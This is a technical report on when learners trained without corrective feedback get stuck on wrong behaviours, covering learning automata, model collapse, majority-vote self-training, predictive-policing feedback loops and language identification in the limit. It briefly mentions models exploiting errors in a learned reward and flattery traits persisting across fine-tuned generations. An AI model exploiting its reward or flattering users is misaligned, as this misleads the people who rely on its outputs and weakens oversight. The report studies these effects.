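# Recoverability of learned behaviours when corrective feedback is absent in training

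## What it means for a learner to be stuck

Corrective feedback is evidence from outside a learner against something it currently does, such as a penalty for a wrong answer, a counterexample, or a batch of fresh real data. Some common ways of training language models supply little or none of it. They strengthen the responses that earned a reward and do nothing to the others (a positive-only signal), or they use training text and rewards that come from the model itself (a self-generated signal). A model trained this way can settle into a behaviour that further training never revises. Researchers disagree about whether that state is permanent, slow to leave, or reversible once outside information returns.

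Suppose a model has two methods for answering a certain kind of question. Method A is right 60 per cent of the time and method B 90 per cent, but the model starts out using A for 80 per cent of its attempts. In training, a program checks each answer. A right answer makes the model more likely to use the same method again, while a wrong answer has no effect.

On average, a rule like this favours B, but a single training run can go the other way because B gets few attempts early on. The two probabilities must sum to one, so each success for A makes B rarer, and a lucky streak for A can nearly eliminate B. If each training step draws eight answers and B has fallen to one attempt in a thousand, B appears in about one step in 125. At one in a million, it appears in about one step in 125,000. At exactly zero, it never appears, so it can never earn the reward that would bring it back. Meanwhile,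 A still fails four times in ten, but those failures don't change either probability. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes a similar trap for a learner that always picks the action with the best record so far, where a few unlucky early draws leave the better action "starved of data".

### The working vocabulary

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses among its possible responses, such as the 80–20 split between A and B. Sampling means drawing a response according to those probabilities. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the model in its current state. According to the glossary of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people who tune models on human preferences use the term more loosely, for responses from the same version of the model. On-policy training matters in the example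 of A and B because once the model stops producing a response, the trainer no longer sees it.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. For choices with probabilities pᵢ, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A model that uses A and B equally often has an entropy of one bit, the most that two options allow. A model that uses one of them 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and a model that always uses the same one has an entropy of zero.

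A model with low entropy may still be able to produce good answers. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of about 92 per cent. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) treats pass@1 as a sign of how confidently a model produces a correct response, and pass@k at large k as a sign of which problems it can still solve. A related term is coverage, which is high when only a few samples are needed to see one of the best responses.

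A verifiable reward comes from an outside check of correctness, such as a known answer or a suite of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, describes it as a program that checks the answer, unlike a reward from a learned model, which costs more and is easier to exploit.

The last item is the reference policy, a stored copy of the model, usually from before the reward training began. Trainers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a measure of how far the model's current probabilities have moved from the stored copy's, multiplied by a weight β. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a model trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training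 recipes leave the penalty out. The penalty pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, which may also have been wrong. It can keep some probability on alternative behaviours, but it provides no information about which of them is correct.

### Traps, and things that only look like traps

The mathematics of getting stuck mostly uses Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, a chain with two states, X and Y, might move from X to Y with probability 0.1 at each step and from Y to X with probability 0.3. In the long run, it spends three quarters of its time in X, wherever it started. A process whose long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting point is called ergodic.

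If the chance of leaving X is instead zero, X becomes an absorbing state. A process that starts in Y reaches X after about three steps on average and never leaves.

If the chance of leaving X is instead one in a billion per step, the process is formally ergodic again and has no trap, but leaving X takes a billion steps on average. Such states are nearly absorbing, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from people treating them as either absorbing or not.

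In training, the state is usually the whole policy or all of the model's parameters, and a step is one update or one new generation of the model. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) formally defines collapse as convergence to an absorbing state. Older work on learning automata, which are simple devices that adjust a few action probabilities after each reward or penalty, also divides update rules into absorbing and ergodic ones. An absorbing rule locks into one action, and the starting point affects which action that is, while an ergodic rule never locks in. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (Hassan, Oommen and Yazidi, 2022) explains that engineers prefer absorbing rules where the environment stays the same and ergodic rules where it changes. Locking in is therefore sometimes what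 the designer wanted, but it does harm when the learner locks into the wrong behaviour or when the right behaviour later changes.

### Three kinds of missing correction

Training without corrective feedback can mean training without penalties for the errors that the model samples, without data from outside the model, or without an outside judge of correctness. A system can lack one of these and still have the others.

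Penalties are the easiest to misread, because a score of zero sometimes acts as a penalty and sometimes doesn't. In the small case, a wrong answer scored zero and changed nothing. But GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, draws a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average score from every score. With two right answers out of eight, scored 1 or 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers then count for +0.75 and the wrong ones for −0.25, before GRPO rescales these numbers, so the zero has become a penalty. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore gets no correction from GRPO, even when the checker is perfect.

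Outside data matters most where a model learns by imitating text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. In one version they kept no original text after the first round. In another they mixed in a random tenth of the original text at each generation, and performance fell only slightly, even though nobody marked any output as wrong.

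Majority-vote training has no outside judge. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same unlabelled question many times, and the trainer rewards the answers that match the most frequent one. When the majority is wrong, the wrong answer is rewarded and the correct minority gets nothing. The wrong answer then becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes breaking this loop by having tools check the answers before the votes are counted. With GRPO's subtraction, the scheme does penalise answers, but it penalises them for disagreeing with the majority, so a correct answer can be penalised too.

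| Training set-up | Penalties for sampled errors | Outside examples to imitate | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward, learning from right and wrong answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Verifiable reward, learning from right answers only | No | No | Yes |
| Majority vote over the model's own answers | Only for disagreeing with the majority | No | No |
| Imitating the previous model's text | No | No | No |
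| The same, with a tenth of the original text kept | No | Yes | No |

### Three meanings of "permanent"

A state is strictly permanent when the probability of leaving it is zero. This happens in the simplest mathematical version of model collapse, where each generation takes its probabilities from the frequencies in a finite sample from the previous generation. If an outcome is absent from one sample, its probability is zero in every later generation.

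A learned behaviour is permanent in the practical sense when the learner could leave it, but would take far too long for that to matter. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer held 95 per cent of the probability. In the sets of questions that they went on training for 300 steps, no rival answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. The losing answers remained possible in principle, because the model computes its probabilities with the softmax formula, which gives every answer a probability above zero. The result is strong evidence that escape is rare within such a run, but it cannot show that escape is impossible.

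A learner that is certain to get stuck eventually may also take a very long time to do so. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that fears of model collapse are overblown, calculate how long the same frequency-copying model takes to reach an absorbing state. The expected number of generations grows in proportion to the amount of data times the entropy of the starting distribution. They estimate that, with web-scale data, developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing the onset of collapse. Real language models are not frequency counters, so this figure doesn't predict how long they would take, but it shows that a proof of eventual absorption is not enough to conclude that a learner will get stuck in practice.

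Conditional permanence lasts only as long as the training signal stays the same. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse majority-vote training with an added term that pulls the policy towards spreading its choices evenly. When the weight on that term is below a lower boundary, only collapsed policies are stable. Above an upper boundary, only spread-out policies are stable, and between the two the outcome depends on where the policy starts. For ten possible answers, groups of sixteen samples and no rescaling of the rewards, they put the boundaries at 0.363 and 0.766 when one answer leads and the others are tied. A policy that has collapsed onto one answer will therefore stay collapsed at a weight of 0.5 but spread out again at 0.8. Because the added term treats all answers alike, it preserves their order, so it can bring a lost answer back into the samples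 but can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that the policy favours.

Researchers who claim irreversibility often do not specify which of these they mean. In the abstract of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) call the damage from a wrong majority "irreversible". In the body, they make a practical claim that is conditional on this kind of training: the affected problems "rarely recover", and escape becomes increasingly unlikely. Their remedy skips updates on such problems only some of the time, to leave room for recovery. Shumailov and colleagues also write of "irreversible defects", but their proof concerns infinitely many generations and their experiments cover a few. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, some of them conflicting.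 They complain that authors often omit the timescale.

### Where the two sides part

Some researchers hold that any closed loop ends in lock-in. They argue that a learner gets evidence only about what it produces, so it stops learning about anything it stops producing, and small losses add up. Shumailov and colleagues prove this for the simplest case. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five self-generated rewards on a small model, each with its own tuned settings, and concludes that such rewards eventually lead to collapse whatever the tuning, although two of the five had not collapsed after a full pass through the training data.

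The other camp holds that the loop is rarely closed and is easy to open. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the text on the internet remains available after a model is trained. They report that when synthetic text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it, the model's average error on real data no longer grows without limit, although they expect some rare material to disappear. In learning automata, Hassan and colleagues turn an absorbing rule into an ergodic one just by capping every action's probability slightly below one. The camp's argument is strongest for pretraining, the initial training on huge collections of text. It applies less well to majority-vote training, where the designers close the loop on purpose because the method is meant to work without labels.

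The disagreement comes down to five questions.

- Does the probability of a lost response ever truly reach zero? Copying frequencies from a sample can delete an outcome outright, while a softmax never does. Shumailov and colleagues reply that computers store numbers with limited precision, so that even a neural network has a finite set of states to get trapped in.

- Do penalties help? Zhu and colleagues trained one model only on its correct answers and found that its pass@k fell below the untrained model's once k went above 8. Training only on the errors avoided this. But a penalty moves probability towards other answers that the model already finds plausible, and there may be no good one among them.

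- Can a model that grades itself correct a wrong answer? The 1,792 decided questions suggest not. Yet *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that held-out problems with a wrong majority answer acquire a correct one about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. These were problems outside the training set, which may benefit from what the model learns on other questions.

- Can correct feedback restore a model that has already collapsed? Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, rewarded a coding model for its own confidence and then switched to real test results for 40 steps. After 50 steps of the confidence reward, the model caught up with one that had real results from the start (15.1 against 15.4 per cent accuracy). After 105 steps it reached only 12.0, and 40 steps is a short time in which to call anything lost.

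- Do traits such as flattery behave like wrong answers? Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits and trained successive generations on their predecessors' output. With plain imitation the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew reliably only when the same model went on learning, round after round, to prefer its own recent responses, and the authors did not run that experiment on flattery.

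## Why learners that are rewarded but never penalised can settle on the wrong choice

The oldest exact argument that a wrong choice can become permanent comes from the theory of learning automata. One standard rule adjusts an automaton's action probabilities only after a success, as in the opening example of methods A and B, and mathematicians have worked out when an automaton using this rule can settle permanently on the worse action.

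### The reward-inaction rule

The rule's full name is linear reward-inaction. Suppose the learner picks action i, which has probability pᵢ, and the action succeeds. The rule raises pᵢ by a fixed fraction g of the distance left to one and shrinks every other probability by the same fraction:

pᵢ → pᵢ + g(1 − pᵢ), and pⱼ → (1 − g)pⱼ for every other action j.

A success moves the action up by a step set by the fraction g, and a failure changes nothing. With g = 0.1, an action at 0.5 moves to 0.55 after a success.

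In *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?* (2004), Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès trace the rule to mathematical psychology and, independently, to engineering. They illustrate it with a fund divided between two traders. Each day the owners check one trader, picked with a probability equal to his share of the money, and increase that share if he did well. The owners don't penalise bad days, so as not to discourage the traders.

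Certainty in any one action is an absorbing state under this rule. If pᵢ = 1, a success adds g × 0 and a failure adds nothing, so the learner never picks another action, even if action i fails 99 times in 100.

A learner that starts with some probability on every action can get stuck even though it never becomes certain. Each success multiplies the probabilities of the other actions by 1 − g, which shrinks them but never to zero.

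### How the better action gets lost

Take a new pair of actions. A always pays, B pays half the time, and the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 on each. Write x for the current probability of A. On any attempt, the possibilities are:

- the learner tries A, with probability x;
- it tries B and B pays, with probability (1 − x)/2, and x falls to (1 − g)x;
- it tries B and B fails, with probability (1 − x)/2, and nothing changes.

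Failures of B only use up time. Leaving them out, the chance that B pays before the learner next tries A is

[(1 − x)/2] ÷ [x + (1 − x)/2] = (1 − x)/(1 + x).

If B pays before the learner tries A, x falls and the same calculation applies with the new value. The learner never tries A if this happens every time, so the chance of never trying A is the product of (1 − x)/(1 + x) over x = 0.5, 0.5(1 − g), 0.5(1 − g)² and so on.

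For g = 0.5, the first four factors are about 0.33, 0.60, 0.78 and 0.88. They approach one so quickly that the product of all the factors stays above zero, at about 12 per cent. For g = 0.1, the product is about 0.003 per cent, or one run in 31,000. Both figures are lower bounds on the chance of settling on B, since a learner can also settle on B after trying A a few times. With g = 0.5, runs in which the first reward comes from A and the learner never tries A again add another 2 percentage points.

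A's success rate doesn't appear in the product, so the chance of never trying A would still be 12 per cent if A were rewarded only 60 per cent of the time. That rate has no effect until the learner tries A. B's success rate does matter, because x could never fall if B were never rewarded. The learner can therefore get trapped only if the wrong action sometimes earns a reward.

In these runs x never reaches zero, but the learner gets stuck because x shrinks so fast that its chances of trying A, added up over all future trials, come to a small finite total. Once A is down to 1 per cent, the same product gives about a 4 per cent chance that the learner ever tries it again if g = 0.5, and 18 per cent if g = 0.1. Lamberton and Pagès, in *How fast is the bandit?*, prove that, as long as the step never grows, the learner tries the better action only a finite number of times in every run that fails.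 A probability above zero, such as the softmax formula gives a language model's lost answers, is therefore not enough to ensure that the learner keeps trying an action.

### How small the step must be

The rule's average behaviour helps explain why people trusted it. If A is rewarded with probability p_A and B with a lower probability p_B, the average change in x on each attempt is g(p_A − p_B)x(1 − x), which is positive whenever x is between zero and one. A learner that followed this average exactly would always end up choosing A.

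Real runs also have noise, which in most learning procedures of this type helps by pushing the learner away from unstable resting points. It can't do that here when x is close to zero, because a success for B then moves x by only gx, and a success for A, which would move x a long way, almost never happens. Lamberton and colleagues call this a noiseless trap.

They prove that with any constant step the chance of settling on B is at least (1 − x)^(1/(p_B g)), where x is now the starting probability of A. In the example with g = 0.5 this is about 6 per cent, half the exact figure for never trying A. They also prove an upper bound on this chance, which shrinks in proportion to g when g is small. In the example, the upper bound is about 4 per cent at g = 0.01 and 0.4 per cent at g = 0.001. At g = 0.1 it is 49 per cent, which is too high to be of much use to a designer.

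A designer can therefore make settling on the wrong action as unlikely as desired, but the learner then takes longer to settle. Narendra, Mukhopadyhay and Wang (2015), in *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models*, simulated the rule with a step of 0.015. A typical run took about 500 attempts to settle with two actions and 2,000 with ten. They note that with a larger step, the learner settles faster but is wrong more often.

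The other option is to let the step shrink as training goes on, for example by setting it to C/(n + C) on attempt n, where C is a constant. While the learner is using only B, A's probability then falls roughly like n^(−C·p_B). The learner is certain to come back to A if these probabilities have an infinite sum, which happens when C is at most 1/p_B, or 2 in the example. If C is larger, the sum is finite and the learner may abandon A for good. Nobody knows p_B in advance, but it can't exceed one, so C = 1 always guarantees a return to A. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as those proportional to 1/√n, never guarantee it if B is sometimes rewarded.

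The safe choice, C = 1, can make learning extremely slow. Lamberton and Pagès show that in this case the share of the worse action, B, falls like n^(−(p_A − p_B)) after n attempts. If the two actions pay 60 and 50 per cent of the time, halving B's share takes about a thousand times as many attempts as the learner has already made. If they pay 51 and 50 per cent of the time, it takes about 10³⁰ times as many. The learner cannot settle on the worse action permanently, but its mistake can outlast any real training run.

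### What a penalty changes

The linear reward-penalty rule treats successes the same way, but after a failure it multiplies the chosen action's probability by 1 − g and divides the removed probability equally among the other actions. If the learner chooses B with probability 1, B's first failure gives A a share of g. Certainty is therefore not absorbing unless the chosen action never fails, so Narendra and colleagues class the rule as ergodic.

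The price is that the learner doesn't commit. With two actions, the average push on A's share is zero when A and B produce failures equally often, counting how often the learner uses each. If A fails with probability c_A and B with probability c_B, the balance is at

x = c_B/(c_A + c_B).

The two methods from the start of the report are right 60 and 90 per cent of the time, so they fail 40 and 10 per cent of the time. The better one ends up with 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent, of the attempts, wherever the learner began. The learner is then right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if it always used the better method.

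Designers can make the penalty smaller than the reward. Lamberton and Pagès, in *A penalized bandit algorithm*, multiply the step by a factor ρ after a failure and study what happens as the steps themselves shrink. For any constant ρ between zero and one, the learner converges to a mixture in which the better action has more than half. In the same example, a penalty one tenth the size of the reward gives the better method about 97 per cent. (They assume that both actions sometimes fail. If one never does, as with A in the earlier example, it takes everything.)

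If ρ fades to zero, the learner can settle completely on the better action. The penalty must not fade faster than the step size, and the product of the two must sum to infinity over the run. Making both proportional to 1/√n satisfies these conditions and requires no knowledge of how often each action is rewarded. The penalty becomes negligible beside the reward, but near the wrong action its cumulative effect is still enough to push the learner away.

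In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues could find no work on how much reward a learner loses by locking in to the wrong action. Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2018), in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms*, measure this loss as regret, the reward lost compared with always using the best action. If a rule has any chance of locking in wrongly, its expected regret grows in proportion to time. In the example with g = 0.5, a 12 per cent chance of locking in wrongly, and so losing half a reward on every attempt, gives an expected loss of at least 0.06 rewards per attempt, indefinitely. With the fading penalty, regret grows no faster than the square root of time.

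That guarantee weakens as the worse action's success rate approaches 100 per cent. The learner receives a penalty only when an action fails, so it gets almost no correction for a worse action that nearly always succeeds. Gadat and colleagues fix this by sometimes applying the penalty after a success as well, and the square-root bound then holds for every pair of success rates. The added penalty carries no information about which action is better, and helps only by keeping the learner trying the other one.

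### A floor in place of a penalty

If the extra attempts are what matters, a designer might supply them directly. *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a test that separates the two remedies. The learner chose among 27 options, arranged as a three-level tree with three branches at each fork and a separate automaton choosing at each one. The best option was rewarded 97 per cent of the time and the others between 30 and 65 per cent. The run had four phases of 50,000 rounds each. At each change of phase, the best option moved to a different main branch, and the reward rate of the previous best fell to 30 per cent.

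Armstrong ran each rule with and without a floor that kept every probability at about 1 per cent or more. Another rule, proportional reward-penalty, also takes probability from an action that fails, but divides it among the other actions in proportion to their current probabilities. The table gives the share of rounds that earned a reward.

| Rule | No floor | Floor of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction | 63.1% | 87.7% |
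| Linear reward-penalty | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Proportional reward-penalty | 72.2% | 80.1% |

Without a floor, reward-inaction locked in to one path. After a switch, it stayed on that path and earned 30 per cent until the schedule happened to make it the best option again. With the floor, reward-inaction ranked first, although it still did not adjust after failures. Linear reward-penalty never locked in, but it spent many rounds on poor options. Armstrong calculates that at a single fork where three actions fail 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time, linear reward-penalty settles on choosing them about 65, 22 and 13 per cent of the time.

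A learner trained with proportional reward-penalty can still get trapped, despite the penalty. In a longer run with a single switch, its success rate stayed at about 50 per cent throughout the second half, while it left untried an option that succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When a failing option loses probability, almost none of it goes to an option whose probability is already close to zero. The floor removed this problem too.

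Even with the floor, the learner needs time to rediscover the right choice. When Armstrong shortened the phases to 20,000 rounds, floored reward-inaction succeeded 85 per cent of the time, and with phases of 2,500 rounds only 63 per cent. But the reward-only learner in this test had lacked attempts at the alternatives, and once it made them, its rewards were enough. Hassan and colleagues describe the opposite change, which Oommen made in the 1980s by adding an artificial barrier to an ergodic rule to make it absorbing. Whether an automaton locks in depends on how its rule behaves near certainty, and penalties are only one of the things that affect this.

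### Early luck without a trap

A learner can also keep trying every option and still never undo the effects of early chance. The standard model of this is the Pólya urn, which holds some red and some black balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

Lamberton and colleagues show that a Pólya urn is equivalent to the reward-inaction rule with two actions that are always rewarded and a step size inversely proportional to the number of balls. The share of black balls converges to a random value. If the urn starts with r red and b black balls, this value follows a Beta(b, r) distribution. If it starts with one of each, the distribution is uniform, so a final share between 5 and 10 per cent is as likely as one between 50 and 55 per cent.

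Neither colour dies out, and both keep turning up forever. Nothing in the urn is an absorbing state, yet the process isn't ergodic either, since its long-run behaviour depends on the first few draws. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and on average new balls arrive in just the proportions already there. (With a constant step, two equally good actions do worse: the learner ends up entirely on one of them, and each wins with a probability equal to its starting share.)

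### The policing loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used the urn to study software that decides where to send police. In their simplest version, one officer covers two areas and draws a ball each day to decide which to visit. The system adds a ball of that area's colour only if the officer finds a crime there. It gets no information about the area the officer didn't visit. The researchers' goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

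If crime is equally common in both areas, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, which represent past records. Suppose two areas with the same crime rate begin with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. By the paper's formula, the first area would keep getting about 62 per cent of the patrols, and more patrolling would never show that the two areas have equal crime rates.

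If the rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends all patrols to the area with more crime. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the second area ends up with every patrol, although a proportional division would give it 52 per cent. This would be a success for an automaton designed to find the best action, but it is a failure here because the purpose is to measure both rates. The shift is also slow when the rates are this close. Based on the urn's average behaviour, the number of balls must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the first area's balls to the second's halves.

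A simulation based on drug crime in Oakland moved towards the wrong allocation faster, partly because old records were gradually removed from the urn. The two areas started with 609 and 379 balls and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first area's correct share of police was 56.7 per cent, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending it 100 per cent.

The repair, which needs no penalty and no new source of data, is to draw a second ball after the officer finds a crime and record the crime only if the two colours differ. If an area gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes found there and 10 per cent of those found in the other area. If s is the first area's share of patrols, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two crime rates, the chance of adding a ball for the first area is s × λ₁ × (1 − s), and for the second it is (1 − s) ×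 λ₂ × s. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates, whatever the current patrols. In the Oakland simulation, the urn then moved towards the correct split.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial prediction system, without changing the system itself. In simulated years without the filter, PredPol's predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the true ratio. With the filter, they were still noisy but varied around that ratio. Such a correction works only while the officer sometimes visits both areas, because if s were exactly one, there would be no observations from the second area to reweight.

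Unlike discovered crimes, crimes that residents report reach the system wherever the officer goes. The paper is right that such reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it, though by its own formula the remaining error can be small. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the area with the 10 per cent rate gets 46.4 per cent of the patrols. Its correct share is 47.6 per cent, and discoveries alone would give it nothing. For the two Oakland areas, the formula gives the first about 60 per cent instead of 56.7.

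These results assume that residents report crime, and officers find it, at rates that match the true crime rates. The authors call this assumption generous because real crime reports vary by area and by type of crime. Without it, they expect the runaway loop to remain, and their repair may no longer work.

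## When a learner that sees only correct examples can retract an overgeneral rule

A reward-only automaton gets stuck because it stops trying the better action. A learner that studies correct examples keeps receiving evidence whatever its current rule is. It can still get stuck if its rule is too broad and it changes the rule only when an example contradicts it.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a simple case with two candidate languages, where a language is a set of strings. One contains all strings, and the other contains all strings of even length. Suppose the even-length strings are the true language and the learner starts with "all strings". Every example has even length and also fits "all strings", so no example contradicts the learner's rule and the learner never abandons it. A single odd-length string marked as incorrect would correct the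 learner's mistake.

A learner that starts with the rule "even length" can't get stuck on it, because if the rule is wrong, an odd-length string will eventually appear and the learner will switch. But the learner can never be sure the rule is right, because the next example might be the first odd-length string.

### What correct examples can identify

In 1967 Mark Gold studied this problem as a game. An adversary picks a language from a list that the learner knows and presents its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string the learner guesses a language from the list, but nobody tells it whether the guess was right. The learner identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

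Gold proved that no learner can always settle on the true language from correct examples alone for some simple collections, such as the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show the difficulty with sets of integers, and a simplified version of their argument needs only "all integers" and, for each s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, "all integers from −s upwards". An adversary presents 0, 1, 2, … until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that may be the truth. The adversary then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then moves on to −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often. A learner that avoids this by settling on "all integers" will stay wrong if the truth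 is "from −5 upwards".

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections avoid the problem. Each language L must have a finite set of strings, called its tell-tale, such that no other candidate contains the tell-tale and lies strictly inside L. If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a way to list the tell-tales. In the two-language case, any odd-length string is a tell-tale for "all strings". "All integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside "from −s upwards" for a large enough s. Every finite collection meets Angluin's condition, because for each candidate strictly inside L we can pick a string of L that the candidate lacks, and these strings together form a tell-tale.

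Tell-tales let a learner adopt a broad rule safely. The learner goes down the list and guesses the first language that fits all the examples and whose tell-tale has appeared among them. The true language contains that tell-tale, so it can't lie strictly inside the guess. If the guess is wrong, the true language must therefore include some string outside it, and that string will eventually appear as an example and contradict the guess.

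### Preferring narrow rules and noticing absences

Linguists call a simpler version of this remedy the subset principle. Among the rules that fit the examples, the learner chooses one whose language lies inside the others. It then starts with "even length" and broadens its rule only when a new example doesn't fit. The learner has to know which languages lie inside which, and sometimes there is no narrowest rule. If the candidates are the multiples of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on, the example 0 fits all of them and each has a narrower one after it. The narrowest rule can also be too narrow to be useful. If the candidates include every finite set of strings, the narrowest rule that fits is always the list of examples so far, so the learner never arrives at an infinite language.

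The learner can also draw conclusions from the absence of expected examples, which linguists call indirect negative evidence. Suppose examples arrive at random and half of them would have odd length if "all strings" were true. The probability of seeing twenty even-length strings in a row would then be about one in a million. That is a good reason to drop "all strings", even though none of the twenty contradicts it.

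The strength of this evidence depends on how often the learner expects the missing form to appear. If only one string in a thousand had odd length, a run of twenty strings would all be even 98 per cent of the time, and the run would have to reach about 3,000 before that probability fell to 5 per cent. In Gold's game the learner can't conclude anything from the absence of odd strings, because the adversary can hold them back for as long as it likes.

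Random sampling alone doesn't make a collection learnable if it fails Angluin's test. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) strengthens a result Angluin proved in 1988. For any learning method, such a collection contains a language, and a way of sampling from it, for which the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of making wrong guesses infinitely often. The learner that dropped "all strings" after twenty examples did better because it started with information about how common odd strings should be.

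### Traps that come from the search procedure

A learner that can change its rule only in small steps can also get stuck on a wrong rule that isn't too broad. Gibson and Wexler (1994), in *Triggers*, studied a model of how children acquire grammar. In the model, human grammars differ only in the settings of a limited number of switches, called parameters, and children learn only from acceptable sentences. The learner handles each sentence as follows.

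- If its current grammar can analyse the sentence, it changes nothing.
- If not, it picks one parameter at random, flips it and tries again.
- It keeps the change only if the new grammar can analyse the sentence.

Gibson and Wexler call the limit of one flip at a time the Single Value Constraint, and the third step the Greediness Constraint. They excluded parameters for which one setting's language lies inside the other's, because no sentence could move the learner to the narrower setting, but they still found traps.

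Their example has three parameters, which give eight possible grammars. The parameters determine whether the subject comes first or last, whether the object comes before or after the verb, and whether the verb must be the second element of a main clause, as in German. Suppose the target is English-like, with subject–verb–object order and no verb-second rule, while the learner has verb–object–subject order with the rule switched on. The learner hears an adverb–subject–verb sentence, which it can't analyse because the verb comes third. Putting the subject first fails because the verb-second rule still applies, switching off the rule fails because the subject still comes last, and moving the object fixes neither problem. The learner needs to make the first two changes together, but it tries only one at a time and rejects each, so it keeps the wrong grammar however many such sentences it hears.

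Berwick and Niyogi (1996), in *Learning from Triggers*, modelled this learner as a Markov chain with the eight grammars as its states. They calculate the probability of moving to a neighbouring grammar by taking the share of target sentences that the neighbour can analyse and the current grammar can't, then dividing by three because the learner picks the relevant parameter one time in three. If two of the twelve sentence patterns in the target language meet this condition, the probability is 2/12 × 1/3, or 1/18 per sentence. The target grammar is always an absorbing state, but if a wrong grammar is also absorbing, a learner that reaches it can never leave.

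There are 56 ways to pair a starting grammar with a different target, and in 12 of them the learner may never reach the target. Gibson and Wexler listed only the six in which failure is certain. In five of those, the starting grammar is absorbing, meaning the learner can never leave it, and in the sixth, the starting grammar inevitably leads to one that is. They missed the other six because they checked only whether the learner had some route to the target. In these cases the learner can also end up in an absorbing grammar that is not the target, and Berwick and Niyogi put the chance of failure at between 8 and 50 per cent.

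Gibson and Wexler proposed that children begin with the verb-second rule off and can't switch it on until they have heard enough sentences. This makes failure unlikely but still possible. For one starting grammar, Berwick and Niyogi put the chance of failure at 0.4 × (31/36)^t if the rule stays off for t sentences, or about 0.5 per cent when t is 30.

Dropping either constraint removes the traps. A learner that can flip several parameters at once has some chance of jumping straight to the target. A learner that flips one at a time, but keeps the change whether or not it helps, can leave any wrong grammar. In Berwick and Niyogi's simulations, both learners also reached the target faster than the original one. Berwick and Niyogi add that the second learner would avoid such traps in any set of parameters, but this holds only if no wrong grammar covers the whole target language. The learner still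 changes its grammar only after a sentence it can't analyse, so it would never leave one that was too broad.

### Correct output without the correct rule

A learner may not need to identify the rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan change Gold's game so that the learner produces a string after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is correct and absent from the examples so far. They call this generation in the limit and prove that it is possible for any collection of infinite languages that can be put in a numbered list, including collections for which Gold's theorem rules out identification.

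In the integer example, if the smallest number so far is −3, every candidate language that fits the examples contains all the integers above −3. The learner can therefore easily keep producing new correct integers forever without finding out whether the true language has a smallest integer.

Other collections have no such common core, so in the general method the learner works through the numbered list, considering one more candidate at each step. It discards the candidates that the examples contradict. Of the rest, it keeps those that lie inside every surviving candidate earlier in the list. These form a nested chain, and the learner produces a string from the narrowest.

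To see why this works, suppose the true language is number 40. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of it. Once that has happened and the learner has reached number 40, that language stays in the chain. Any later language in the chain is contained in it, so everything the learner produces from then on is correct.

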